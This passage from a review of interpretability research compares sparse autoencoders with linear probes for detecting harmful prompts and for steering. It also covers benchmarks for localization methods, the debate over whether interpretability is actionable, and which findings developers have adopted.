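| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | **0.433** | **0.450** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | **0.209** | **0.281** |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less spread than the messy ones. But consistency was only about 0.2 in both larger models, so even these features' effects varied considerably from one text to the next. The most useful predictor differed between models. When Duan switched to a Llama autoencoder with four times as many features, the ranking no longer reliably reduced spread but still improved consistency.

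The ranking could save an engineer some trial runs, but the experiment doesn't measure the quality of the steered text or compare steering with prompting. The features that spread least also may not be the ones an engineer needs.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They chose the task partly because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar data.

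The training set contained 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful sentence.

An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

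Part of the problem is information that the autoencoder discards. If $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction of an activation $x$, a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

and a probe on the reconstruction loses the second term. Smith and colleagues found that such a probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the discarded part contains some of the evidence of harmful intent.

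The autoencoder did help the team find flaws in their data. For example, its features revealed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences. This cleaning may have helped the ordinary probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws. The paper also tested probes with scarce data, rare categories and wrong labels, and found that adding autoencoder probes to a collection of standard classifiers gave no consistent gain.

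*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why good reconstruction may not be enough. It tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, citing their own results and other groups' failures in steering and unlearning. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior in a model.

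### What the probe comparison tests

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued in a reply to the report that these experiments don't test the main claims about autoencoders. He said that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because relying on a few concepts doesn't guarantee good performance on new data. One of the report's authors answered that a small gap in performance would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the autoencoder failed to find the relevant concept.

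Marks also argues that a linear probe is not an interpretability method if engineers use it only as a classifier and never study its direction. On that view, a probe outperforming an autoencoder is evidence against interpretability in general. The probes that flag false names and dates in long answers would then be a success for machine learning on activations, but would provide little evidence about the value of mechanistic understanding. The distinction doesn't matter to an engineer, but it affects how much credit research on mechanisms gets for the gain.

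Marks sees more promise in problems where nobody can collect the data a probe needs. Suppose a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies relies on gender, and no labeled examples separate gender from occupation. A researcher could read the features' labels and switch off the features related to gender. This worked in an experiment Marks helped run, but deleting gendered words from the text later worked too. He thinks this suggests the test was easy, and still thinks the approach could help with harder cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

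### Comparing localization methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) measures how accurately a method finds the parts of a model behind a behavior, which steering benchmarks don't. It covers four tasks and five models. One part tests methods that search for circuits. It measures how well the chosen components reproduce the model's behavior at a range of circuit sizes, so a method scores well if even its small circuits reproduce that behavior well. Gradient-based estimates and methods that learn which components to switch off did best.

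The other part tests how well methods locate where a model represents an intermediate result, such as whether an addition carries a 1. A method has to translate an activation into a form that lets researchers change only that result, and the model's answer should then change to match. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from examples of how the answer should change. Autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

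*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. For intermediate results, non-linear translations brought large improvements. But a more flexible translation can also fit patterns that the model doesn't use, so part of the improvement may come from the translation itself.

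The benchmark gives researchers a common way to choose between search methods. It doesn't show whether a more faithful circuit leads to a better edit or a smaller model. The experiments on causal tracing and selective fine-tuning are a reason to test that separately.

### Two views of practical value

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by the decisions it makes possible. It calls a study actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability.

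The paper rates studies on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a study specifies an action, from a vague remark about safety to full implementation details. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action works. The study that described MLP blocks as key-value memories scores low on both because it proposed no specific action, though later researchers built on it. ROME and AlphaEdit score high on both.

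A high score for validation doesn't show which insight was responsible. The key-value description shaped ROME's formula, so it plausibly meets the paper's definition. The case for causal tracing is weaker, because it is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

The paper attributes the lack of practical results to three kinds of barriers. Journals and conferences accept new methods without a demonstrated use, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as mere engineering. Many experiments use small models, predict a single token or omit strong baselines. Engineers need specialized knowledge to apply even the methods that work, and outsiders can't study the internals of closed models. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were still judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

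The paper acknowledges that exploratory research has value and cites David Bau's argument that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. It lists few successes and describes them as a small fraction of the literature.

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2026 survey, which lists over 200 papers and sorts their uses into alignment, capability and efficiency. They argue that adding data and computing power is running into limits, so further progress should come from targeted changes inside the model.

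A long list of applications is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey defines localization broadly. Its six groups of methods include circuit discovery, causal attribution and magnitude analysis, which ranks parts of a model by the size of their weights or activations. The broad definition matters most for efficiency, where a pruning method such as Wanda can work without anyone knowing what the deleted weights do. Including such methods as applied interpretability shows only that internal measurements are useful, which few engineers would dispute. DuoAttention is better evidence for the survey's argument, because its design came from a finding about what certain heads do.

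### What developers have adopted

The clearest cases of adoption in released models are architectural. They include the learned attention bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the Engram table that *Let the Gate Decide* reports in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both developers cite earlier research on models' internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also lists Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The paper credits research on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, with influencing how Mamba selects what to keep in memory.

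In these cases, a finding helped suggest a design, and developers then trained new models with it. Whether the design works doesn't depend on the original explanation being right in every detail.

Anthropic has also used interpretability on a model it released. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as evidence that the company analyzed internal activations during a safety audit. This is a confirmed use of interpretability to inspect a model, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic used it to compress the model, edit its facts or reduce its false statements.

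Most of the evidence on those three goals comes from research demonstrations. The experiments with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't show that any developer uses these methods to maintain a product. The 58% reduction in hallucinations is Goodfire's claim about its own technology.

Some developers have described other solutions to the same problems, such as Meta's refusal training for Llama 3 and OpenAI's low-bit training of gpt-oss. Neither method requires locating a fact or a circuit.

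Developers of closed models don't have to publish how they compress or correct them, so it is easier to confirm from public sources that a company uses a method than to rule it out. Linear probes may plausibly be used more widely, because they take little compute and don't require a theory of how the model works. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use them to monitor advanced models for unsafe behavior, but they were not describing a system in operation.
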